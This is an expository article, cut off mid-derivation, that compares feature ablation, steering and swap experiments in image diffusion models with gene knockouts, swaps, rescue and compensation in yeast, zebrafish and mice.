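# Testing Learned Features in Image Generators by the Logic of Gene Knockouts and Gene Swaps

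## Knockouts, swaps and the inside of an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, have found patterns inside these generators, called features, that become active when the picture contains a particular thing, such as a cat, a door or a patch of red. A feature that is active when a cat appears may play no part in producing the cat. To test whether it does, researchers remove the feature, strengthen it or replace it with another, and compare the pictures. Geneticists have long done the same with genes, and they have a vocabulary for what the results mean.

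When a geneticist disables a mouse's gene for tyrosinase, an enzyme needed to make dark pigment, the mouse grows up white. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might ask an image generator for a man in a hat, find a feature that is active where the hat is, set it to zero, and get the same man without the hat. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar experiment in *DifFRACT*. They suppressed cat features in the image generator FLUX while it worked on prompts for a cat, and the cat disappeared from 88.9% of 36 pictures.

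Both experiments support a limited causal claim. This mouse makes no dark pigment without the gene, and this prompt yields no hat without the feature. Neither result shows that the gene or the feature is *for* the thing that went missing. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, illustrate the difference with a car. A car does not move without gasoline, but a full tank makes it go no faster than half a tank, so gasoline is "permissive". The accelerator is "instructive" because pressing it harder changes the speed. A hat feature could be permissive too. If it actually represented something like "top of a head, seen from the front", removing it might remove the man's hat, but turning it up would never put a hat on anybody.

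In the cat experiment, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activity of the cat features by −60 rather than setting it to zero. Multiplying by −60 pushes the network hard in the opposite direction, so the cat's disappearance shows that these features can prevent a cat. It is weaker evidence that FLUX needs them to draw one.

### What geneticists do to genes

The white mouse is an example of reverse genetics. The experimenter disables a known gene and looks for a change in the animal's observable traits, its phenotype. Forward genetics starts from the trait and looks for the gene. The experimenter typically causes random mutations in many animals, picks out those with an unusual trait and then tracks down the gene responsible. Seymour Benzer and Ronald Konopka found the *period* gene this way in 1971, by looking for fruit flies with abnormal daily rhythms. Anderson and Sternberg recall that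 other researchers had spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell with the daily cycle but turned out to be only outputs of the biological clock.

Geneticists can test a candidate gene's role in a process with four experimental designs. A **loss-of-function** experiment weakens or disables the gene; a knockout disables it completely. If the process then fails to occur, geneticists call the gene necessary for it. A **gain-of-function** experiment makes the gene more active or switches it on where it is normally silent. If the process then occurs in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not, they call the gene sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg stress that both words are shorthand for experimental results. Biologists who call a gene sufficient do not mean that its DNA could produce the process alone in a test tube.

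A gene can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two genes can each do the same job, or necessary without being sufficient, as when several genes have to act together. We therefore learn more from both experiments than from either alone, provided that both test the same gene.

A **swap** replaces a gene with another gene, or with another version of the same gene, and leaves the rest of the organism unchanged. It tests whether the gene's particular content matters or whether anything roughly similar would work. In a **rescue**, the geneticist restores a knocked-out gene and checks whether the lost trait returns. If it does not, something else in the experiment may have caused the loss.

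### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models, and they learn by repairing damaged pictures. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, give the standard account. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so the image is almost intact at early steps and almost entirely noise at late ones. A denoising network takes the noisy image, the step number and a caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real noise.

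To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The denoising network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the result goes through the same network again. Older models need dozens of these denoising steps, while SDXL Turbo, which many of the experiments use, needs one to four. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder then expands the result into pixels.

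With the same prompt, starting noise and settings, the generator makes the same picture again. A researcher can therefore run it once unaltered and once with a feature altered, and attribute any difference between the pictures to the alteration. Geneticists cannot raise the same mouse twice, so they compare littermates or mice from inbred strains.

A network called a text encoder converts each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Together these vectors form the text embedding, which the denoising network in many models uses through cross-attention. Each location in the emerging image produces a query vector $q$, and each word $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The location receives a weighted mixture of the values, $\sum_j w_j v_j$, in which $w_j$ is large where $q$ and $k_j$ match well. The place where a hat is forming can draw heavily on the word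 "hat" while the sky draws on "sunset". Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) report in *One-Step is Enough* that SDXL Turbo uses cross-attention in 11 blocks spread through its denoising network. That network is a U-net, which reduces the image to a coarse grid and builds it up again. FLUX instead keeps text and image in separate streams for its first 19 blocks, with a joint attention operation passing information between them, and merges the streams for the remaining 38.

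Cross-attention is divided into many parallel units, called heads, some of which have specialized functions. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines a model that draws arrangements such as a red square below and to the right of a blue circle. Blocking one head's access to the words for the spatial relation lowered the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had negligible effects, which rules out the possibility that any damage to cross-attention would have scrambled the layout.

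The same network runs at every denoising step, but it uses the prompt more at some steps than at others. Mazur and colleagues traced what drove selected image features in FLUX over four steps and found that the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text stream's cat features during the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. An experimenter who intervened only late would wrongly conclude that the features had nothing to do with cats. Knocking out a gene only in the adult can mislead in the same way, because the embryo needs some genes that the adult does not.

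Some of the older experiments concern generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn one random vector into an image in a single pass through the network (*GANSpace*, 2020). *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that, in a GAN that draws churches, removing the 20 units most specific to trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, and forcing 20 door units on inserted doors.

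### Activations, features and concept embeddings

While a network runs, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. In the blocks of SDXL Turbo that Surkov and colleagues studied, the activations form a 16 by 16 grid with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each location. Neurons, the elementary units that produce these numbers, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to treat a single neuron as a gene, though it is the obvious candidate. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) therefore formally define features as directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a particular mixture of many neurons and can be present in varying degrees. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is the closest thing a network has to pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits.

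Researchers commonly look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, a companion site to the work of Surkov and colleagues, describes it as a two-layer network that reconstructs its input while only a few of its hidden neurons are active. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector $h$ as

$$h \approx s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots + s_n f_n$$

where each $f_i$ is a fixed feature vector and most of the coefficients $s_i$ are zero for any given input. The first layer, the encoder, computes the coefficients; the second, the decoder, holds the feature vectors. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs on pictures for 1.5 million captions, one SAE for each of four blocks. Their best ones have 5,120 features, of which 160 can be active at any one location.

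An SAE feature thus has two parts, a coefficient and a vector. The coefficient $s_i$ shows where in the picture the feature is active, and people usually name a feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most. Experimenters add the vector $f_i$ to the activations, or subtract it from them, to turn the feature up or down. Good evidence about one part is not necessarily evidence about the other. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise and tests feature vectors directly. In one of its examples, with the target "red dress", doubling the strength of the chosen feature brought the dress no closer to the description and nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

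Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that SAE features were reliable for detecting and locating objects, but that editing the features often produced severe visual artifacts and activations unlike those that normally occur in the generator. They removed objects more cleanly by using the features only to find the object, then replacing the activations there with ones from patches that did not contain it. The artifacts are a problem for the comparison with gene knockouts. When an edit ruins the whole picture, a missing object is little evidence of what the feature does, just as a behaviour missing from a dying animal is little evidence of what the knocked-out gene does.

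A concept embedding is a vector meant to carry one concept, and it often enters the generator from outside. *Visual Concepts Tokenization* (2022) describes a network that converts an image into a fixed set of vectors, or concept tokens, each intended to hold a single attribute, such as the colour of an object or of the background. Replacing one token and decoding the set again produces a variation of the image. *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (2024) feeds such tokens to a diffusion model through cross-attention, where the words of a prompt would normally go. Swapping the tokens for one factor between two images then shows whether only that factor changes. These models have separate slots built in by design, whereas an SAE has to find its units in a network that was not designed to have them.

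### Ablation, and the four designs in a network

To ablate a part of a network is to replace its activation with some value that does not carry the original information. Three replacements are common:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* gives it the value it takes on another input, often one drawn at random.

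The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result. Zero is an arbitrary value for an ordinary neuron, and later layers may seldom have received it in training, so a spoiled picture could reflect the unusual value more than the missing information. This is the usual reason for preferring the mean. An SAE feature is normally zero, which makes zero ablation easier to defend.

Many edits to image generators set features to negative values, as the cat experiment did. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, searches for a removal strength between 0, which silences the chosen features, and −50, which reverses them. The search stops at the weakest setting at which a simple classifier, applied to that layer's activations, detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it had been. Baker subtracts only the chosen features' contribution from the activations, because an SAE never reconstructs its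 input perfectly, and putting the whole reconstruction back into the generator would alter the picture even with every feature intact.

Baker's work is also the clearest case of loss and gain of function together. The method picks up to 64 features for an object, suppresses them in pictures that would contain the object, and then adds the vectors of the same features to pictures of something else. Anderson and Sternberg point out that when an experiment manipulates a group of neurons, some may be responsible for the loss and others for the gain. The same could be true of a group of features, so showing that the group is "necessary and sufficient" doesn't show that any one feature in it is either.

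*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) performs a literal swap in a model of 3D shapes. It replaces every occurrence of one position feature with an equal amount of another, and parts of the shape move from the old feature's region to the new one's. Surkov and colleagues perform a looser swap in SDXL Turbo. They generate a pig and a bunny from the same noise, then rerun the bunny prompt while subtracting some of the bunny's features and adding some of the pig's. The result is an animal with visual traits of both.

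Turning one thing into another takes more than removing the first. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed dog features on dog prompts, the dog disappeared in 29 of 36 pictures, but a cat replaced it in only one. They had also found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing that feature alone never produced a cat. Reversing it along with the dog features produced one in 36.1% of pictures, but the strengths differed between the conditions, so the comparison is not clean.

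The counterpart of gene rescue starts with a generator edited to stop drawing a chosen concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) add feature directions from the original model to the edited one and check whether the concept returns more often than with matched random features.

| Genetic design | Network counterpart | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
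| Loss of function (knockout) | Ablate or suppress a feature | Does the property disappear or weaken without it? | Mazur and colleagues: cat features in FLUX |
| Gain of function | Add the feature where it is normally inactive | Can it bring about the property in an otherwise ordinary picture? | Baker: object features added to pictures of other objects |
| Swap | Put one feature or concept embedding in another's place | Does the result follow the content of the part? | *Features Emerge as Discrete States*: one position feature for another |
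| Rescue | Restore a feature after its removal | Does the lost property return, and only with the right feature? | Shi and colleagues: original directions added to an edited model |

Forward and reverse genetics have counterparts too. Baker distinguishes work that starts from a feature and asks which concept it matches, which resembles reverse genetics, from work that starts from a named concept and looks for its features, which resembles forward genetics. But Baker ranks features by how much more active they are on the concept than on other things, and this correlation only identifies candidates. In forward genetics, a mutant fly with a broken body clock is already causal evidence, and researchers only have to locate the mutation. Component attribution comes closer to forward genetics because it scores parts of a generator by the estimated effect of deleting them.

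The word "knockout" is common in interpretability. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) "knock out" attention heads in small language models, and compare their wider approach to that of a neuroscientist who studies injuries and perturbs brain function in animals. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) formally defines a knockout as removing a set of nodes from a network's computational graph while leaving everything else in place. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses the term as a standard heading. For diffusion models, Nguyen and colleagues describe setting parameters to zero as "knocking out" those parameters.

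Researchers who borrow the term from genetics rarely adopt the rest of the genetic argument. Of the earlier methods Baker reviews for finding a concept's features, one had a score only for removing them, another had a score only for inserting them, and a third had neither.

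## What gene knockouts and swaps have shown, and how they mislead

Geneticists have taken knockouts furthest in baker's yeast, where they have deleted almost every gene. Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, removed 5,916 genes, one per strain, or about 96% of the genes then known. They replaced each gene with DNA containing two short sequences unique to that strain, which work as bar codes. Yeast could lose any one of about four-fifths of these genes and still grow on a rich glucose medium. Geneticists call the other 1,105 genes, or 18.7%, essential. An earlier set of 2,026 deletions, in *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999), gave a similar figure of 17%.

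Many of the survivors were still worse off. About 15% of them grew slowly even on the rich medium, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. Giaever and colleagues examined 4,401 strains under a microscope and found that 673 had cells of an unusual shape or size. Other strains grew well until the medium changed. The team grew the surviving strains together and measured how quickly each bar code became rarer. When they replaced glucose with galactose, they found ten genes that yeast needs to grow best on galactose. Earlier work had missed all ten, although galactose use is one of the best-studied processes in yeast. In strong salt, 62 strains grew poorly, and 47 of these were not previously known to be sensitive to it. A knockout may have no visible effect only because nobody has yet tested the condition in which the gene matters.

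Giaever and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of inferring what a gene does from when it is active. They took genes whose messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copy from which a cell builds protein, increased under a given condition, and asked whether yeast needed those genes to grow well there. Yeast needed fewer than 7% of them in galactose, 3% in alkaline medium and 0.88% in strong salt. Many of the genes yeast did need in these conditions showed no significant change in activity. Duplicate genes may account for part of this mismatch, because a gene can do useful work that another gene would do if it were missing. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about naming an image feature after the pictures that activate it.

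Some of the apparent effects were false because the deletions, though exact, removed DNA that belonged to more than one gene. Yeast without *YKL037W* grew poorly on galactose, probably because the deletion had damaged the beginning of a neighbouring gene that yeast needs to use that sugar. Deleting *YDL023C* seemed to reveal a new gene for coping with high concentrations of dissolved substances, but *YDL023C* overlaps *GPD1*, which geneticists already knew had this role.

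### Losses that matter only in combination

Redundancy is one reason why so many knockouts have so little effect. Among the non-essential yeast genes, 8.5% had a close relative elsewhere in the genome, compared with 1% of the essential ones. If two related genes can do the same job, deleting one leaves the other to do it. But duplicates cannot be the whole explanation, because more than nine-tenths of the non-essential genes have no such relative. A cell can also reach the same result by different routes that use dissimilar genes.

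To find such cases, geneticists delete two genes at once. When yeast survives without gene A and survives without gene B but dies without both, they call the pair synthetic lethal. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes and measured how well each one grew. To decide whether a double mutant is surprisingly sick, one first needs an expectation. The usual one multiplies the effects of the two single losses:

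$$\varepsilon_{AB} = f_{AB} - f_A\, f_B$$

Here $f$ is a mutant's growth as a fraction of normal. If yeast grows at 90% of the normal rate without A and at 80% without B, it should grow at 72% without either ($0.9 \times 0.8$). A double mutant that reaches only 50% has $\varepsilon = -0.22$, a negative interaction. Synthetic lethality is the extreme case in which $f_{AB}$ is zero. In a positive interaction, the double mutant grows faster than expected.

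Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. At a threshold of 0.08 in either direction, an average gene interacted negatively with about 100 others, or 2% of those tested. Redundancy is therefore widespread, but a geneticist who picked a second gene at random would usually miss it.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that one gene can stand in for the other. The two may do different jobs in a process that can tolerate one fault but not two. Losing an essential gene kills the cell, so no other gene can fully replace it, yet essential genes had about five times as many interactions as non-essential ones. Costanzo and colleagues tested essential genes using mutants whose proteins fail as the temperature rises, and grew the yeast at a temperature where the proteins still partly worked. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same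 molecular machine, 63% interacted negatively. Each protein has its own place in the machine, and the machine fails when two of them are defective.

Positive interactions can also mislead. When two non-essential genes contribute to the same molecular machine, deleting both often does no more harm than deleting either one, because the first deletion has already stopped the machine. An experimenter who saw only the small added effect of the second deletion might wrongly conclude that the second gene does little.

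Testing genes in pairs can also miss backup among larger groups. Yeast has a family of membrane pumps, the ABC transporters, whose members can do one another's jobs. These genes showed unusually few pairwise interactions, which Costanzo and colleagues attribute to the extensive backup within the family. If three or more pumps can do the same job, removing two may still change nothing.

The result also depends on the trait being measured. Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, point out that synthetic lethality always refers to some phenotype. In yeast this is usually growth or death, but an animal has many more. A roundworm can still crawl backwards after losing either of two classes of neurons, AVA or AVD, but not after losing both. Towlson and Barabási used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate the effect of every possible loss of two or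 three neurons out of 279. They predicted that 57 of the 38,781 pairs would reduce control of the muscles although neither neuron mattered alone, and that 46 of about 3.6 million triplets would matter only as triplets. These predictions come from a diagram and cover only control of body muscles. They suggest that most of the damage from multiple losses comes from parts that already matter singly, and that the exceptions are few and hard to find by guessing.

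### When the organism responds to the mutation

A redundant gene can perform another gene's function whether or not that gene has been removed, whereas in compensation the removal changes the activity of other genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of compensation after a gene knockout to yeast in 1969. It became a pressing problem much later, when zebrafish researchers began disabling the same genes by different methods and found that the effects on the animals differed.

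The best-known case is *egfl7*, a gene for a protein in the material that surrounds the cells of blood vessels. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, bred fish with a damaging mutation in the gene and saw no obvious defect. They also injected normal embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making protein from a particular mRNA. Geneticists call this a knockdown because it only reduces the amount of protein made from the gene. The injected fish had severe blood vessel defects, even though their gene was intact.

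The morpholino might have been toxic for reasons unconnected with *egfl7*, or the mutants might still have been making some working protein. Rossi and colleagues tested both explanations by injecting the morpholino into the mutants. A general poison should have hurt the mutants as much as their normal siblings, and if the mutants had been surviving on leftover protein, blocking its production should have hurt them too. Instead, the mutants were less sensitive to the injection than their siblings. The team then compared proteins and mRNA in the two kinds of fish and found a set of genes that were more active only in the mutants. The products of some of these genes could rescue fish injected with the morpholino. Researchers saw the same pattern in another gene, *tmem33*, whose mutants had normal blood vessels and resisted a morpholino that harmed other fish.

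*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) reports that the breakdown of a mutated gene's faulty mRNA, rather than the loss of its protein, makes related genes more active. When mutant fish were given normal mRNA from the affected gene, the related genes stayed more active than usual. Many damaging mutations put a stop signal too early in the mRNA, and cells recognise and destroy such copies. Disabling *upf1*, a gene needed for this process, abolished the compensation. Injecting healthy embryos with RNA that decays quickly caused compensation even though the embryos' own gene was intact, but a version that resisted decay did not. Genes whose sequences resembled the decaying mRNA were the most likely to become more active.

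If decaying mRNA is the trigger, then a deletion large enough to leave no mRNA should produce a sicker animal than a small mutation does. When El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted all of *egfl7*, the fish had pronounced defects in their blood vessels.

| How the experimenters disabled *egfl7* | Its mRNA | Related genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mutation inside the gene | Cells make it and then degrade it | More active | No obvious defect |
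| Morpholino | Cells make it but cannot build protein from it | No increase | Severe defects |
| CRISPR interference, which blocks copying of the gene | Cells cannot complete it | No increase | Severe defects |
| Deletion of the whole gene | Cells make none | Weaker increase | Pronounced defects |

All four methods aim at the same loss, and the animal's condition depends on how the experimenter brings it about.

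Compensation can make a knockout appear to have the opposite effect, as well as hide its effect. *Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells* (2025) reports experiments on immune cells that kill their targets by releasing toxic granules. When the researchers cut into the protein-coding part of the gene *Cdc42*, related genes became more active and the cells released more granules than usual. When they cut the promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying starts, there was no sign of compensation and the cells released slightly fewer granules than usual. The first experiment alone would suggest that *Cdc42* restrains granule release, but the second suggests that it helps. The promoter cut disabled the gene less efficiently, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable, but the change of direction is still worrying.

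Another case from 2025 concerns the genes that position a fish's front fins. In *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning*, fish with small mutations in both *hoxb5a* and *hoxb5b* had normal fins. The researchers then deleted all of *hoxb5b* in fish that already lacked a related gene cluster. Three of 120 embryos had no front fins, where the rules of inheritance predicted seven or eight. Others with the same deletions had short front fins. Deleting the whole gene revealed a role that the small mutation had hidden, though it did not produce the defect reliably.

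Researchers have since worked out more of the mechanism. Faulty mRNA decays outside the nucleus, but the genes that respond are inside it. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) disabled genes across the whole genome to find the link. They identified ILF3, a protein that binds RNA and moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Without ILF3, the compensating gene became less active in mutant cells and stayed the same in normal ones. The team also compared two ways of disabling genes in human cells, one that leaves faulty mRNA and one that prevents the gene from being copied into mRNA. They found 754 gene pairs in which disabling one gene raised the other's activity more when faulty mRNA was left behind. These pairs are candidates, and each still needs to be confirmed.

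Not every organism compensates in this way. In *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026) studied 282 wild yeast strains with 2,863 mutations between them, each damaging one copy of a gene while the other stayed healthy. Cells destroyed the faulty mRNA, but there was no clear sign that the healthy copies became more active in response. Marszałek and colleagues allow that compensation may occur for particular genes, but their result rules it out as the general reason yeast tolerates so many deletions.

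Other forms of compensation can occur even when the whole gene is deleted. In mice, the protein Rpl22 normally destabilises the mRNA of a closely related gene, according to *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (2025). Without Rpl22, however it is lost, that mRNA becomes more stable. Zebrafish mothers also supply their eggs with mRNA and protein, as Flannery, Mowla and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Impact of maternal compensation on developmental phenotypes in a zebrafish model*. A mutant embryo can therefore start with the product of a gene it lacks.

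When a knockout has no effect, a backup gene may be hiding it, but that explanation can be tested. *Met regulates endoderm migration in zebrafish* (2026) tested it in fish without the gene *hgfa*. Its relative *hgfb* did not increase in these fish, which counted against compensation. When *hgfb* was also blocked to check for ordinary redundancy, the tissue that forms the gut still moved into place, and its relative width was 0.468 in the mutants and 0.473 in normal fish. Since neither form of backup from *hgfb* accounts for the missing effect, the simplest reading is that this movement doesn't depend on *hgfa*.

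### One gene, several traits

A knockout can also affect several traits at once, which is called pleiotropy. In horizontal pleiotropy, the gene's product takes part directly in several processes. In vertical pleiotropy, the product does one thing that several traits depend on.

The yeast gene *GCS1* looks like a case of vertical pleiotropy. Yeast without it grows poorly in high concentrations of salt or sorbitol, in alkaline medium and on a medium with few nutrients. Cells need the *GCS1* protein for secretion, the process that delivers other proteins to the cell's surface and beyond. Giaever and colleagues suggest that without it, the membrane proteins that yeast relies on in each of these conditions may not work. The three defects would then follow from one direct effect, though a list of them might suggest that the gene has three functions.

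Knockouts alone cannot show which kind of pleiotropy is present. Costanzo and colleagues gave yeast genes a pleiotropy score based on how varied their interaction partners were. The genes for Hsp90, a protein that controls many signalling pathways, scored among the highest. A high score means that losing the gene affects many processes, which would be true of either kind of pleiotropy. A better test of the explanation for *GCS1* would be to restore secretion by some other means. If all three defects went away, secretion would be the common cause. If only one did, the gene would have other functions too.

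### What a successful swap shows

A knockout compares having a gene with lacking it, whereas a swap compares the gene with another gene. Two mouse genes, *Hoxa3* and *Hoxd3*, descend from a common ancestor and help lay out the embryo's body. Mice without *Hoxa3* lack a thymus, and mice without *Hoxd3* have malformed bones at the top of the neck. The knockouts alone would suggest that the two proteins do different things.

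Greer, Puetz and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Maintenance of functional equivalence during paralogous Hox gene evolution*. They swapped the protein-coding parts of the two genes and left in place the surrounding DNA, which controls when, where and how strongly a gene is active. Each protein could perform the other's functions. Greer and colleagues concluded that the proteins are equivalent, and that the two genes have different roles because the embryo uses them in different amounts.

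The swap is consistent with the knockouts, which show what each gene contributes in the normal animal. A normal mouse needs *Hoxa3* to form a thymus, and *Hoxd3* in its usual place does not make up for its loss. The swap shows that this difference lies outside the proteins, which are interchangeable when the same surrounding DNA controls their production. The genes themselves still have different roles.

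In *Systematic humanization of yeast genes*, Kachroo, Laurent and colleagues (2015) swapped genes between much more distantly related species. They tried to replace each of 414 genes that yeast cannot live without with its human counterpart. The human gene kept the yeast alive in 47% of cases, although the two lineages separated about a billion years ago. Sequence similarity partly predicted which swaps would succeed, but the process a gene belonged to was a better predictor. Most genes for making sterols, a class of fats that includes cholesterol, were replaceable, while those that start the copying of DNA generally were not.

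Survival in a laboratory culture is a fairly lenient test. It shows that the human protein can do what the yeast most urgently needs, but not what else the protein does in a human body, with its many tissues and long embryonic development. Failed swaps are even harder to interpret. The human protein may have lost the ancestral function, or it may have kept the function but be unable to fit the yeast proteins it has to work with. The fit between proteins is a plausible part of the explanation, because genes in the same process tended to succeed or fail together.

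A related gene can replace a missing one when researchers supply more of it, even if it would not do so naturally. Zebrafish need the gene *smyd1b* for healthy muscle. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, a review, describes an experiment in which fish without *smyd1b* recovered when researchers supplied extra *smyd1a*, a closely related gene. Without the extra supply, the mutants' own *smyd1a* did not become more active, and it did not do enough to keep their muscles healthy. A swap or a forced increase measures what a related gene can do, while a double knockout comes closer to measuring what it contributes in practice.

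### Controls

Geneticists use several controls to deal with these errors. The most direct is rescue, which means putting the missing gene back. Rescue can expose accidental damage to a neighbouring gene and show which part of a gene matters. When El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues put ILF3 back into cells that lacked it, the compensating gene became more active again. Versions of ILF3 without the parts that bind RNA largely failed to do this. But rescue does not prove that only one gene can do the job. In the *egfl7* experiments, products of other genes rescued the fish.

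The next safeguard is to make more than one mutant. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, warns of confirmation bias in reverse genetics. A researcher who chose a gene for its suspected role and then sees the expected defect has little reason to keep checking. An independent mutation in the same gene is unlikely to come with the same accidental damage. *Zebrafish and CRISPR* (2026), a review, recommends comparing two such mutants, for instance one with a small change and one missing a whole functional region, and confirming that the mRNA or protein is gone. It also recommends rescue, and double mutants where a gene has a relative. *Zebrafish reveal new roles for Fam83f in hatching* (2024) reports making four mutant lines of one gene in the hope that at least one would escape compensation.

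Comparing several mutants of a gene is useful only to the extent that their mutations differ. Two small mutations that each leave decaying mRNA may both provoke compensation, in which case their agreement would be misleading. It helps to measure how much mRNA remains. *A genetic modifier links integrin α5 to the phenotypic variation* (2025) reports that in zebrafish, an early stop signal in the gene *fn1a* left its mRNA at 25.4% of the normal level, while a large deletion left 0.5%.

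That work also shows why mutants and normal animals need a matched genetic background. Even among fish with the large deletion, some had worse heart defects than others, and the researchers traced variation among the mutants to a difference elsewhere in the genome. If mutants come from one family and normal animals from another, such a difference can be mistaken for an effect of the knockout, so Rossi and colleagues compared their mutants with siblings. Cultured cells need the same precaution. *Same hydrolase knockouts, different outcomes* (2026) describes hamster cells that had lost the same genes but differed in their traits and gene activity, depending on the order of the edits. To make successive edits, researchers repeatedly grow a new culture from a single cell, each time also selecting whatever else is unusual about that cell.

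In a conditional knockout, a gene works normally until the experimenter uses a chosen signal to disable it, perhaps only in one tissue or only in adulthood. This lets researchers study genes that an embryo cannot live without, and it leaves less time for compensation. The temperature-sensitive yeast mutants give similar control over a gene's product. Anderson and Sternberg point to a parallel in neuroscience. An animal may take days or weeks to recover from surgery that destroys part of its brain, and in that time other parts can take over. Several comparisons have found that briefly switching off a brain region disturbs a behaviour that survives the region's permanent destruction.

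It is less obvious which of the two results to trust. Brief silencing may reveal a contribution that recovery from a lasting loss would hide. But it may also disrupt other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one and could perform the behaviour well enough once they had adjusted. This disruption can make the silenced region look more important than it is.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

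Geneticists have used the words "necessary" and "sufficient" for about seventy years. In 2018 Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued that biologists should stop using them, and Anderson and Sternberg wrote their essay in reply. Anderson and Sternberg say the Yoshiharas start from formal logic, where necessary and sufficient conditions define a class of things. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because all squares have these properties and any polygon that has them is a square.

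A gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary for it, and no one can rule out that other genes are necessary. The Yoshiharas propose replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing".

Anderson and Sternberg accept these facts about genes but deny that the facts matter to the phrase, because geneticists use it to report experimental results, not to define anything. They seem to be right about the choice of words, since "indispensable" is no more precise than "necessary", and a reader who misunderstood one would probably misunderstand the other.

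The Yoshiharas' complaints about evidence are more substantial. One is that necessity may be trivial. If an animal stops fighting after losing the neurons that move its legs, those neurons were necessary only because a weakened animal does not fight. Anderson and Sternberg answer that the experiment is still informative, but that further experiments must establish whether the neurons' role is direct. The Yoshiharas also object that a gene can be important even if removing it has no effect, because of redundancy and compensation. Anderson and Sternberg agree completely.

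The two sides differ most over how useful the tests are. The Yoshiharas write that they have "never seen a single case" in which the phrase "necessary and sufficient" helped anyone understand biology. Anderson and Sternberg respond that for decades researchers looked for the origin of cancer in changes to the cell's membrane and internal skeleton, until genetic tests identified the genes that cause it. As with the body clock, correlated activity alone had made it hard to tell what to study. Anderson and Sternberg regard tests of necessity and sufficiency as a first step that shows researchers where to look.

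This defence works best for positive results. It is harder to apply to *egfl7*, which appears unnecessary for normal blood vessels in zebrafish after a small mutation but necessary after a full deletion. Anderson and Sternberg acknowledge that a gene necessary under some experimental conditions may be unnecessary under others, and they favour stating the conditions where there is room. For example, they would accept that a gene is sufficient "when mis-expressed", meaning active at an unusual time or place. An equally careful statement about *egfl7* would be that zebrafish need it for normal blood vessels unless other genes become active enough to replace it.

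## What removing or exchanging a part can prove

Experiments on *egfl7* can mislead in the same ways as experiments on a system of two or three equations, where the reasons are easier to see.

Suppose that a toy image generator has a handful of features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and that a classifier gives every picture a hat score $Y$, from 0 for no hat to 1 for an unmistakable one. An experimenter removes feature $a$ from a picture of a man in a hat. The **total effect** of $a$ is the drop in the score when everything that depends on $a$ is free to respond. The **direct effect** is the drop when the experimenter holds every other feature at the value it had before. If $c$ is another feature, and $c(1)$ and $c(0)$ are its values with and without $a$, then

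$$\text{total effect} = Y\big(1, c(1)\big) - Y\big(0, c(0)\big)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y\big(1, c(1)\big) - Y\big(0, c(1)\big)$$

where the first number in each bracket is the value of $a$.

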